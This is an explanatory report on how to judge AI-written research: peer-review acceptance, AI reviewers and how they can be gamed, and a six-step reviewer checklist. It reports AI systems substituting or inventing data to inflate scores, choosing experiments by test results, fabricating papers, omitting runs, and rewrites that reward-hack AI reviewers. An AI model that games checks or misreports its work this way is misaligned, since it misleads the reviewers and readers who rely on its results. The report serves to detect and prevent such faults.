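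## What acceptance by reviewers shows

Checking the numbers could not have revealed the false improvement in Miyai and colleagues' image test, but a reviewer who knew the field might have spotted it. Peer review is supposed to catch such mistakes, and developers often cite acceptance by reviewers as their best evidence that a system does real research. The reviewers don't work for the developer, and human scientists have to pass the same test. But acceptance means little if bad papers often get through, and a developer can keep submitting papers until one is accepted.

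### Three papers at a workshop

In 2025, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by the second AI Scientist to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR workshop that collects negative results in deep learning. The team had permission from the conference's leaders, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

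The team gave the system the workshop's theme and picked the most promising outputs at each stage. To choose the final three papers, they checked that the idea fitted the theme, that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and that the formatting was right. Nobody edited the papers. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored lower.

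The paper passed the first round of review, and the organisers said they would probably have accepted it. But the team had agreed in advance to withdraw all three papers, whatever the reviewers decided, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had rules for such work. The paper therefore never received a final decision.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for ICLR's main conference. If three papers each have a 70% chance, at least one will get in about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). The AI Scientist's one acceptance is slightly worse than three typical submissions would achieve, but three papers are too few to show a real difference, since one acceptance or none would happen about 22% of the time. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could do as well, though a student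 might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. Jeff Clune estimated that the system took 15 hours and about $140.

The test doesn't show how an unscreened batch of papers would have done. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementation of the main idea among the system's common failures, and they screened for it before any reviewer saw the papers. Still, they reported both failed submissions and sent papers nowhere else, so readers can work out the success rate, which few other announcements allow.

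### Main conferences and a venue for AI authors

Intology's Zochi passed a harder test when ACL accepted its paper for the main conference. The paper describes Tempest, a method that searches many possible conversations for one that gets a language model to break its safety rules. People checked the work and answered the reviewers, so Zochi shares the credit for the acceptance with them. The acceptance would also be less impressive if reviewers had rejected many other Zochi papers.

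*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports a similar success but claims less for it. The researchers used their system to extend a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. They checked and edited the manuscript, and ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted it for a main conference talk. They stress that they submitted only one paper and that human researchers produced it using the system as a tool.

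A larger set of results comes from Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 that required an AI system as first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, reviewed 253 complete papers. Human experts, who couldn't see the AI reviews, then reviewed the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 out of 6. The organisers accepted 48.

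Authors had to state how much of each stage AI had done. Papers whose authors credited AI with at least 95% of every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers, so about 12% of them were accepted, compared with about 21% of the rest. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to involve more people. That is plausible, but the gap could be chance because only about seven of these papers were accepted. Papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage were about as common among acceptances (55.3%) as among submissions (56.7%).

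The AI reviewers found some real faults, including a paper that named one biomarker as the best in one place and another elsewhere. But their scores differed widely, with GPT-5 giving an average of 2.30 and Gemini 4.23. On the papers that experts also graded, Gemini's scores differed from theirs by an average of 2.73 points, more than half the range of the scale. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless" when the human reviewer suspected that the authors had reported only favourable results. Because the experts read only papers that the AI reviewers had passed, nobody knows how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

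The organisers also ran an automated search for every reference. Only 44% of the submissions had no suspicious ones. The others contained at least one reference that the search couldn't find, though some of those may exist.

### When two committees read the same papers

Human reviewers disagree too. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 by giving the same papers to two independent committees. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the results for the 166 papers that both committees finished reviewing:

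| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If both had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 39%. The reviews therefore contained some information, but Committee 2 rejected almost half of the papers that Committee 1 accepted.

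In 2021, NeurIPS repeated the experiment with a random 10% of its submissions, after the conference had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found that the committees disagreed about 23% of papers, and that a rerun would change about half the list of accepted papers.

The 2021 experiment also shows how much a second attempt at review can improve a paper's chance of acceptance. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee recommended it and nobody found a fatal flaw. Of the 882 papers with two committees, 92 were accepted that would otherwise have been rejected. In four other cases, one committee recommended a paper that the conference then rejected for a fatal flaw.

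In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who were programme chairs of the 2014 conference, attributed half of the variation in its quality scores to reviewers' subjective views. Over the next seven years, higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. Reviewers may therefore be better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones, although citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

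Reviewers also check less than outsiders may assume. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's core arguments, not to verify every line, and automated matching often assigns papers to reviewers who don't know the topic. A reviewer who reads only the manuscript can't tell whether the author ran an experiment ten times and reported only one run. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, cite a test of how well an auditor detected hidden faults in AI-generated research, such as leaked test data. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% of the time with the files from the research process as well.

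### Submitting until a paper gets in

Suppose a weak paper has a chance *p* of acceptance each time someone submits it. The chance that it gets in at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In the 2014 results, Committee 2 accepted 22 of the 123 papers that Committee 1 rejected, which suggests that 18% is a realistic value for *p*. The table also shows a venue that accepts fewer weak papers and one that accepts half of them.

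| Attempts | *p* = 5% | *p* = 18% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 14% | 45% | 88% |
| 5 | 23% | 63% | 97% |
| 10 | 40% | 86% | 99.9% |

The formula also applies to *n* different papers that each have the same chance of acceptance, which is the more worrying case for automated systems. A human team has to wait months to resubmit a paper, but a developer could generate ten and submit them all at once. If they were as good as the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014, the developer would need between five and six on average to get one acceptance. At Clune's estimate of $140 per paper, that would cost about $780.

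For a single paper, the formula can overstate the chance of eventual acceptance, which makes review look less selective than it is. The 18% is an average, and the rejected papers probably included near misses as well as hopeless cases. If half of them had a 36% chance each time and the other half had none, the average would still be 18%, but only about 49% would be accepted within ten attempts, not 86%. However, authors can use each set of reviews to improve the paper, or just to make it sound better, which could raise its chance at the next attempt.

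Hiding failed attempts makes an acceptance much less informative. In the 2014 experiment, papers that Committee 1 had accepted had a 51% chance of acceptance by Committee 2, 2.9 times the chance for papers Committee 1 had rejected. If each paper had five independent attempts, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 97% for the first group and 63% for the second, a ratio of only about 1.6. A reader told that "our system's paper passed peer review" can't tell whether it took one attempt or several unless the developer gives the number of submissions.

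Human researchers also resubmit rejected papers and rarely mention the rejections. But a developer usually cites an acceptance to show what the system can do, and one success out of an unknown number of attempts is poor evidence for that.

### How the AI Scientist's own reviewer did

AI reviewers are an attractive alternative because they can grade every paper a system writes, including the ones nobody would submit. Lu and colleagues built the newer version of their reviewer on OpenAI's o4-mini and tested it against ICLR's decisions. They used papers from 2017 to 2024, which might have been in the model's training data, and papers from 2025, which could not have been. They compared the results with the agreement between the two NeurIPS committees in 2021.

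| Reviewer | Accepted papers that people rejected | Rejected papers that people accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| AI reviewer, 2025 papers | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often the reviewer accepts papers that people accepted, and how often it rejects papers that people rejected. The AI reviewer matches human committees on this measure, and Lu and colleagues describe the two as performing on par. But they make opposite mistakes. The human committee rejected many papers that a second committee liked, while the AI reviewer accepted too many.

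That kind of mistake matters most for a system that writes many weak papers. Suppose it writes 100 papers and people would accept ten of them. At the 2025 error rates, the AI reviewer would accept about eight of those ten and 47 of the other 90, so people would agree with only about 15% of its acceptances.

The test also used papers submitted to a human conference, so it doesn't show how well the reviewer detects faults that may be more common in generated papers, such as invented results. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which agents fabricated papers without running any experiments, and some AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. AI reviewers can also disagree about integrity, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude did over papers from *Into the Unknown*.

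### Better scores for the same results

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, examined all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. A detector had labelled 21% of them as fully AI-generated, so acceptance by a human conference in 2026 may depend partly on reviews written by language models.

Baumann and colleagues also had AI reviewers grade a sample of 60 ICLR papers. The AI reviewers' scores correlated only weakly with human scores (0.15) but more strongly with each other (0.49), and their reviews of the same paper were much more alike than people's were. Three AI reviews therefore provide less independent evidence than three human ones. Across about 8,000 papers with both kinds of review, average human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. But this comparison favours people, because the organisers may have trusted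 the human reviews more.

The team then tried what they call paper laundering. They gave a language model the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite. With no human help, this raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Many venues allow AI help with writing, so authors could do the same there without breaking the rules.

Two later studies examined which changes in wording matter. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models make 4,080 rewrites of 120 ICLR papers, with instructions to keep the methods and results the same. Most rewrites changed one aspect of the style in one direction. Five AI reviewers then graded the versions.

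Scores changed most with how strongly a paper presented its evidence and novelty. Stating novelty more assertively raised the average score by 0.19, while stating it more cautiously lowered it by 0.35. Emphasising favourable comparisons raised it by 0.29, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. Fancier vocabulary made almost no difference. An automated system that revises its papers to satisfy an AI reviewer would therefore be rewarded for overclaiming, even if nobody told it to overclaim.

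Some reviewers lowered their scores after changes that led others to raise theirs, and papers with high original scores tended to lose points in any rewrite. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to wording, so a developer can't fix the problem just by asking for a harsher review.

For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR papers. Six AI reviewers consistently preferred the confident versions. Making the English sound more or less like a native speaker's had a much smaller effect. The authors conclude that AI reviewers reward confident rhetoric, but the reviewers could also be penalising heavy hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 0.8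 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones, so the cautious versions were much further from normal scientific writing.

Liu, Wang and colleagues modelled mathematically what might happen if authors and reviewers adapt to each other. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to get accepted, and reviewers choose between checking carefully and relying on superficial signs of quality. In their example, careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of the others, and superficial reviewers do the reverse. An acceptance adds 1 to the author's payoff, while producing exploratory work subtracts 0.2 and producing the other kind subtracts 0.1.

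If a share *y* of reviews is superficial, exploratory work earns 0.45 − 0.2*y* on average, and work designed for acceptance earns 0.35 + 0.2*y*. The two are equal when *y* is 0.25, so authors have a reason to switch to work designed for acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. In the model, the extra submissions then give reviewers more reason to review superficially. The conference would end up accepting the same share of papers, but if papers designed for acceptance are worth 60% as much to science, the total value would fall by 40%. These numbers are invented, and the model doesn't predict that any real conference will end up this way.

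### Asking the people who know the answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) developed shadow evaluations as an alternative to blind review. They gave AI agents the main questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. The papers' authors graded the agents' results on a conference review form.

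One question was whether developers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that analyses tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for graphics chips, and full internet access.

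The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 (reject) and the alarm paper 1 (strong reject). The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments, and both reviewers found the opening ideas sensible and similar to their own early ones. One reviewer also found a minor result interesting, but neither agent made substantial progress on its question.

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs. The agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable paper needs. They responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They rarely abandoned a failing approach and started again. They managed their time and money badly, and both finished with more than half their model credits unspent. They also lost track of instructions during the run. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them before review.

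The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper claiming that signals from inside the model couldn't improve on existing methods. Its experiments were underpowered, meaning too small or limited to detect an effect that might be there. Viet Nguyen, the original author who reviewed it, called the conclusion "a huge leap". A negative result can also be an overclaim, because failing to find a method in six attempts doesn't show that none exists.

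Nguyen also noticed that the detector the agent proposed instead was either identical to one earlier method or part of another. A blind reviewer from a neighbouring field could easily have missed that. The agents also consulted AI reviewers. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance, but an outside one, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendations in their final reports.

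But the agents did not hide or misrepresent their experiments. They dropped their most marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and Nguyen praised the honest account of limitations in the alarm paper. In InnovationEval, by contrast, agents left repeated runs out of their reports.

### How far two papers can be trusted

Two papers are a very small sample, and the team chose the questions. Agents might do better on research that needs less originality, or on questions where a program can score each attempt. The title of the team's essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, makes a general claim about agents, although the subtitle describes the work as "early evidence from two case studies".

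The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The personality reviewer showed some sign of this when he remarked in an aside that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". But his main objections, such as traits that seemed hand-picked and a measure that might be circular, don't depend on who wrote the paper. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work. A stronger test would give human researchers the same six days and have reviewers judge both sets of papers without knowing which were which.

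The core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the experiment's design and their reading of the logs. To limit this risk, they recruited colleagues who disagreed with them and asked 12 collaborators for predictions before the experiment. The median prediction was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a weak accept.

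The most practical objection is that the scaffold, an open-source program called OpenClaw, may have held the models back. A bug repeatedly forced the agents to restart with only a short summary of what had happened. A reader of the essay also pointed out that managing a budget and deciding when to stop exploring may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. The team therefore repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

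The new agent repeated most of the earlier agent's failures, including running underpowered experiments and making no new contribution. It did find and use a dataset with a real change, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. The repeated failures make OpenClaw an unlikely explanation for the original results, but the team spent less time adapting Codex, and a better scaffold might still help. Stronger models have also come out since, so the low scores may not apply to them.

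## How a reviewer can test the claims

In a shadow evaluation, the reviewers have already done the research. Most reviewers haven't, and they usually receive only the finished paper. They can still test its claims in six steps: list the claims, map the method onto earlier ones, ask for an ablation and a fair baseline, trace the main numbers, ask how many attempts the authors discarded, and ask who made the decisions. The first two steps need only the paper and some knowledge of the field, but the rest depend on what the authors will provide.

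### What the paper alone leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much a reviewer gains from seeing the files behind a paper. They first examined two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of AI Scientist, for four hidden faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only the more flattering metric, and using test scores to decide which experiment to report. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes.

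For the benchmark test, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets. It was shown the best score so far on each dataset, but not how difficult the dataset was. The AI Scientist made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it was shown these scores, and 18.0% when they were hidden. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.

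To test for leaks, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Even a perfect method could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the answers. Neither system had seen them, but in four of 20 runs the AI Scientist reported scores of at least 97% because it had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had made up. This was sometimes missing from its papers.

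Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system picked the more flattering metric, but strong evidence of the fourth fault, choosing experiments by their test scores. Researchers normally compare versions of a method on validation data and save the test data for one final measurement. The team gave each system's selection step five finished experiments, then reversed the order of their test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged. Before the reversal, the AI Scientist chose the experiment with the best validation score 82% of the time and the one with the worst validation score never. After it, the AI Scientist chose the one with the worst validation score 49% of the time. A system that selects this way will tend to report lucky results, even if every sentence in the paper is accurate.

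For each fault, the team then had an AI reviewer built on Gemini 2.5 Flash check 200 projects, half of which had the fault.

| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The AI reviewer did little better than guessing when it had only the paper. Adding the files helped most with leaked data, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. The higher figures that Liu, Wang and colleagues cite probably come from another version of this test.

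Real reviewing is harder than this test. The team told the AI reviewer which fault to look for, and planted some of the faults because they were rare in the systems' own work. The team also gave the reviewer the logs and code together, so the test can't show which helped more. But the gap is large enough to justify asking for both.

### Claims and predecessors

A reviewer can begin by copying out every claim of novelty, rigour or autonomy, including those in the title and abstract, and noting the evidence the paper offers for each. The paper might support "novel" with a comparison to named papers or a literature search, or it might offer no evidence. This step takes minutes and shows where the claims in the abstract are stronger than those in the results section. It can't show whether a claim is true, and a modestly worded paper can still contain false results.

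The second step is to describe each part of the method in plain words, without the paper's own terms, and find the most similar earlier method. For example, "resonance graph", from the proposal that Gupta and Pruthi examined, becomes "a table of how strongly the answers are connected". It also helps to ask the authors which earlier method is closest to theirs and how theirs differs, since a vague answer suggests they never compared them.

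A close match can show that a part is old, but searches miss too much for the lack of a match to show that it is new. Even if every part has a match, the combination is new if it does something the parts don't do separately. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers who object to a lack of novelty to provide references, which protects authors by giving them a specific comparison to answer.

### The ablation and the baseline

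The third step is to ask for an ablation of the part that the paper calls new. Deleting the part is often too easy a test, because almost anything may be better than nothing. Replacing it with the equivalent part of the closest earlier method is more informative. The baseline should get the same computing time as the new method and be tried with as many settings. If the researchers tried 40 learning rates for their own method and one for the baseline, the measured improvement may come only from the extra tuning.

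An ablation can show whether the new part accounts for the gain on the data tested, but not that the part is new or that the authors' explanation of why it works is right. It can also overstate the part's contribution if the authors chose all the other settings to suit it, so they should tune the versions with and without the part separately.

### Runs, discards and decisions

The fourth step is to trace the headline numbers, usually the three or four in the abstract, to the runs that produced them. For each number, the reviewer needs the settings, the version of the code and the original log, not a summary the agent wrote afterwards. The reviewer should use the log to check both the number's value and what it measures, because most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were real results with the wrong description. Tracing can expose a mislabelled or invented result,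 but a correctly traced number may still come from an experiment that tested the wrong thing.

The fifth step is to ask how many ideas the system proposed, how many experiments it ran, how many papers it wrote and how many times the authors had already submitted this one. These counts help a reviewer judge how much of a result could be luck. Large numbers aren't a fault, since trying many ideas is a sensible way to do research. Authors can leave attempts out, so a count that the scaffold records automatically is more reliable than one from memory.

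The last step is to ask who made each of the eight decisions that make up a project, from choosing the question to selecting what to publish. When one agent picks other, specialist agents, a disclosure has to describe the workflow, not just name a chatbot, according to slides from a research integrity conference (WCRI, 2026). The record should also show who decided which lines of work to drop. *AutoResearch AI* treats work as led by AI, rather than merely carried out by it, partly based on whether people still routinely make those decisions. Even a good record doesn't show what the model absorbed in training.

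### Signs of template filling and of insight

One sign of template filling is that a reviewer could swap the new part for a different one and leave the rest of the paper almost unchanged. Another is an explanation that would fit the opposite result equally well. Other signs are an ablation table that answers no particular question and a motivation that identifies no flaw in earlier methods.

A conference can spot some signs that a reviewer with only one paper can't, such as several papers that report identical experiments with one component changed. ICML (2026), a leading machine learning conference, now treats all of an author's other submissions as prior work, to discourage what it calls "thinly sliced contributions".

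A large gain isn't a reliable sign of insight. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent tune the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes, and about 20 helped, together cutting training time by about 11%. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not ground-breaking research. Most were adjustments to existing settings, and the list would be of little use to someone training a different model.

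Muon, a method for updating a network's weights, came out of a human-run contest in 2024 and cut training time there by 21%. It stands out because it contains an idea people can state, and because developers of much larger models later adopted it. It would still have been an insight if it had saved only 5%.

A modest result can contain a real idea. Suppose a new method removes only 1% of a translation system's errors, but its authors predicted that it would help with sentences containing two negatives, and nearly all of the removed errors are in such sentences. Other researchers can use the explanation behind that prediction even if they never use the method. A reviewer can look for such an explanation by asking the authors where their method should fail, then checking whether it fails there.

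### What "scientific slop" measures

A reviewer without access to the files may want to judge a paper by how it reads. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces six measures of "scientific slop", meaning recurring breaks in the connections between a paper's parts. It tests them on 390 AI-generated papers, each paired with a human-written paper on the same problem, accepted by a leading venue. A measure ranks a pair correctly if it gives the AI-generated paper the worse score, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

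| What the measure counts | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Sections, figures and tables that no other section refers to | 90.5% |
| Content in method diagrams that doesn't help to show the method | 80.9% |
| Citations that the text doesn't relate to other work | 79.3% |
| Papers with a results table but no concrete example | 76.4% |
| Sentences that mostly repeat an earlier section | 72.3% |
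| Main claims in the introduction with nothing leading up to them | 58.6% |
| All six combined | 85.9% |

The combined score did much better than Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable the wording is and ranked 68.7% of pairs correctly. But the measure closest to testing an argument, which checks whether anything leads up to the main claims, was only slightly better than guessing. The best single measure counts cross-references, and even a sound paper can leave a table unmentioned.

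The measures seem to partly reflect a paper's quality. Among papers submitted to ICLR, those with more slop got lower ratings from human reviewers, including for soundness and contribution. Slop also predicted rejection better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025. This may be because authors who assemble a paper carelessly also tend to do weaker research.

The measures are less useful for judging a single paper. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human-written papers, the combined score detects only 27.2% of AI-generated ones. Oh and colleagues warn that the findings don't establish misconduct or an author's intent.

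Oh and colleagues built an editing tool, SciSlopHarness, to fix these problems. One language model revises the paper using a list of the problems and their locations. A second compares every change with the original manuscript, the code and the experiment's results, and reverses any that these don't support. The process repeats for up to three rounds.

That second check matters because a model can improve the scores without improving the paper. When the team gave a model the same list of problems without this check, it removed a repeated sentence along with the four citations in it. In another paper, it filled the conclusion with references to three sections, three tables and two figures. The full tool kept the citations in the first paper. In the second, it added one reference, to a table that supported a claim about robustness, and described what the table showed.

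Without the second check, the tool got closer to the average scores of human papers but broke safeguards, such as preserving numbers and citations, in 23% of rounds. With the check, it broke none. Across the six measures combined, its remaining gap to human papers was 63% smaller than that of the best ordinary revision method.

The tool can therefore improve how a paper connects its claims to its existing evidence, but it runs no new experiments, so it can't fix the research itself. If a paper used an unfair baseline, the tool would make the paper better organised but leave the baseline unchanged.

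### A worked review

Suppose an automated system writes a paper about recognising 40 plant species from photographs, some of which have the wrong label. The abstract, like everything else in this example, is invented:

> We present Tidal Learning, a novel training paradigm that our system discovered autonomously. It raises accuracy from 81.2% to 84.6%, and extensive experiments demonstrate its robustness.

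The reviewer lists one novelty claim ("novel training paradigm"), two rigour claims (a 3.4-point gain and robustness) and one autonomy claim. The paper supports them with a literature search, results on one dataset, and a statement that nobody edited the text.

Next, the reviewer maps the method's three parts onto earlier work.

| Name in the paper | What it does | Closest earlier method |
|---|---|---|
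| Swell weights | Give more weight to photos the model gets wrong | Weighting examples by their error |
| Undertow filter | Drops photos whose error stays high, as probably mislabelled | Filtering out suspect labels |
| Tide line | Sets the filter's cut-off for each species and updates it throughout training | Separate cut-offs, set once before training |

The reviewer can find a match in earlier work for everything except updating the cut-offs, so "paradigm" is too strong. But the paper gives a good reason for the updating. A model takes longer to learn species with few photos, so early in training those photos may look mislabelled. Updating the cut-offs should stop the filter from discarding them.

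The authors tried 40 settings for their method but ran the baseline, ordinary training, with only its default settings. The reviewer asks them to tune every version equally and run each one five times from new random starts.

| Version | Accuracy, all species | Accuracy, ten rarest species |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 83.1% | 61.0% |
| Full method | 83.9% | 66.2% |
| Without swell weights | 83.8% | 66.0% |
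| One cut-off for all species | 83.0% | 58.9% |
| Separate cut-offs, set once | 83.4% | 63.0% |

The swell weights contribute almost nothing. Updating the cut-offs adds 3.2 points on the rarest species compared with setting them once. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.0 to 5.4 points. Across all species, updating adds 0.5 points. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, the interval is −0.2 to 1.2, so this gain could be due to chance.

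The reviewer then checks the headline figure against the logs. The paper reports 84.6% as an average, but it was the best of eight runs, which averaged 83.9%. Of the claimed 3.4-point gain, 0.7 points came from reporting the best run and 1.9 from leaving the baseline untuned. The remaining 0.8 points are the method's lead over a tuned baseline.

When the reviewer asks about discarded ideas, the authors report that the system proposed 60 ideas, tested 14 and wrote six papers. They also disclose an unreported test on bird photos, in which every species had the same number of photos and the method did no better than the tuned baseline. This result undermines the claim of robustness but supports the explanation, because the method should help only where some species are rare. The five runs per version were new, so choosing this idea from the 14 didn't inflate their results through lucky starts,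 though the idea may still happen to suit these particular plants.

Finally, the record of decisions shows that people chose the question and both datasets, supplied the basic training code, and picked this paper from the six. The system proposed updating the cut-offs, wrote the code for it and ran the experiments. The authors can now write an abstract that claims only what they can support:

> Filters that remove mislabelled photos may also remove correctly labelled photos of rare species, which models learn more slowly. Earlier methods set a separate cut-off for each species before training. We update the cut-offs during training and know of no earlier method that does so. On one dataset of 40 plant species, updating raised accuracy on the ten rarest by 3.2 points (95% interval 1.0 to 5.4, five runs per version). We found no clear gain across all species, and no gain over ordinary training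 on a bird dataset with equal numbers of photos per species. An AI system proposed the change, wrote its code and ran the experiments. People chose the question and datasets, and selected this paper from six the system wrote.

The new abstract is less exciting but more useful to someone with a dataset full of rare species. In the first version, the method had two unnecessary names and the promised gain was four times too large.

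### Time, false accusations and gaming

The fair comparison in the plant example requires 185 more training runs, 160 to tune the four other versions and 25 for the final results. That many runs is easy for a small image classifier but impractical for a large language model, so authors working with a large model might have to run the ablation on a smaller one and limit their claim accordingly.

Reviewers also have limited time. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had 42 papers to review for SODA 2027, an algorithms conference, and judged at least 12 of them to be low-quality and heavily AI-generated (Kretschmer, *On AI Disclosures*, 2026). If the six steps took three hours per paper, applying them to all 42 would take 126 hours, or more than three working weeks. A practical compromise is to list the claims and trace one headline number in every paper,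 and save the full procedure for papers that might be accepted or whose claims are unusually strong.

Skimming can also mislead reviewers. Experts gave positive scores to one of Kretschmer's 12 papers after reading its polished opening pages, but they hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance.

False accusations are a serious risk, especially with automated checks. Suppose 10 in every 100 papers have a particular fault. At the error rates in Luo and colleagues' test with logs and code, the AI reviewer would catch about eight of those 10 and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct. A flag therefore justifies asking the authors a question but not rejecting their paper. Applying the same steps to papers written by people would also be fairer, since people leave baselines untuned too.

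Developers can also train systems to pass whatever checks reviewers use. One group admitted in its reply to SODA reviewers that language models had written its entire submission and that the group had never read it. According to Kretschmer, the group described the submission as an experiment to see whether such papers could get past human referees, and planned to use the referees' feedback to train its paper generator.

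If an AI system is trained to pass a reviewer's checks, the harm depends on the check. The system can learn to avoid the word "novel" or add cross-references without doing better research. It could also learn to fake plausible logs if it can edit them. But if it can pass only by beating a properly tuned baseline in runs that someone else can repeat, it will have learned to do part of the research properly.

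### What venues ask authors to disclose

By late 2026, conferences had begun to require some of this information, though rarely the logs. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit. Authors must disclose whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, implemented methods or interpreted results. The policy only recommends disclosing whether AI discovered the research topic or drafted the paper. Authors can therefore comply without revealing whether AI chose the topic, which is one of the most important facts for an autonomy claim.

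NeurIPS requires main-track papers to describe any use of agents or language models that is an important, original or non-standard part of the method, but not use limited to editing or basic coding help. It doesn't allow AI systems as authors, because authors must take responsibility for the work. It encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require reviewers to read it, and its code guidelines don't mention execution logs. Authors' responses to reviews can report new results in up to 10,000 characters, but can't include uploaded files and may link only to code that a reviewer has requested. Such a response has room for a table of runs and discarded ideas, but not for full logs.

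The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view, went further and required people to write most of the text. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that the track rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review, relying mainly on an AI text detector. For another 123, the organisers asked the authors for evidence that they had followed the rules. The authors had to provide a version history showing the paper before AI edited it, just afterwards, and as submitted, and explain how they had checked the changes. The organisers expect such audit trails to become standard. The detector raised no false alarms in a test on permitted uses of AI, such as proofreading, but the test used only ten text samples. A detector also can't show who had the idea or ran the experiments.

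Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, have concentrated on carelessness and volume. In 2026, arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, introduced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain unchecked output from a language model. arXiv's scientific director says a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" (CERN Courier, 2026), such as invented references or leftover comments from the model, including instructions to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, authors must get their papers accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting them, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. The rule catches authors who didn't read their own papers, but it wouldn't catch a false novelty claim in a paper without these signs.

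On 1 October 2026, arXiv also limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once, and rejected papers count towards these limits. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the policy a stopgap and reports that the server received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. arXiv still allows authors to use AI as a tool. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month. Her objection is reasonable for careful researchers who work quickly, but the policy makes it harder to post dozens of variations on one experiment.

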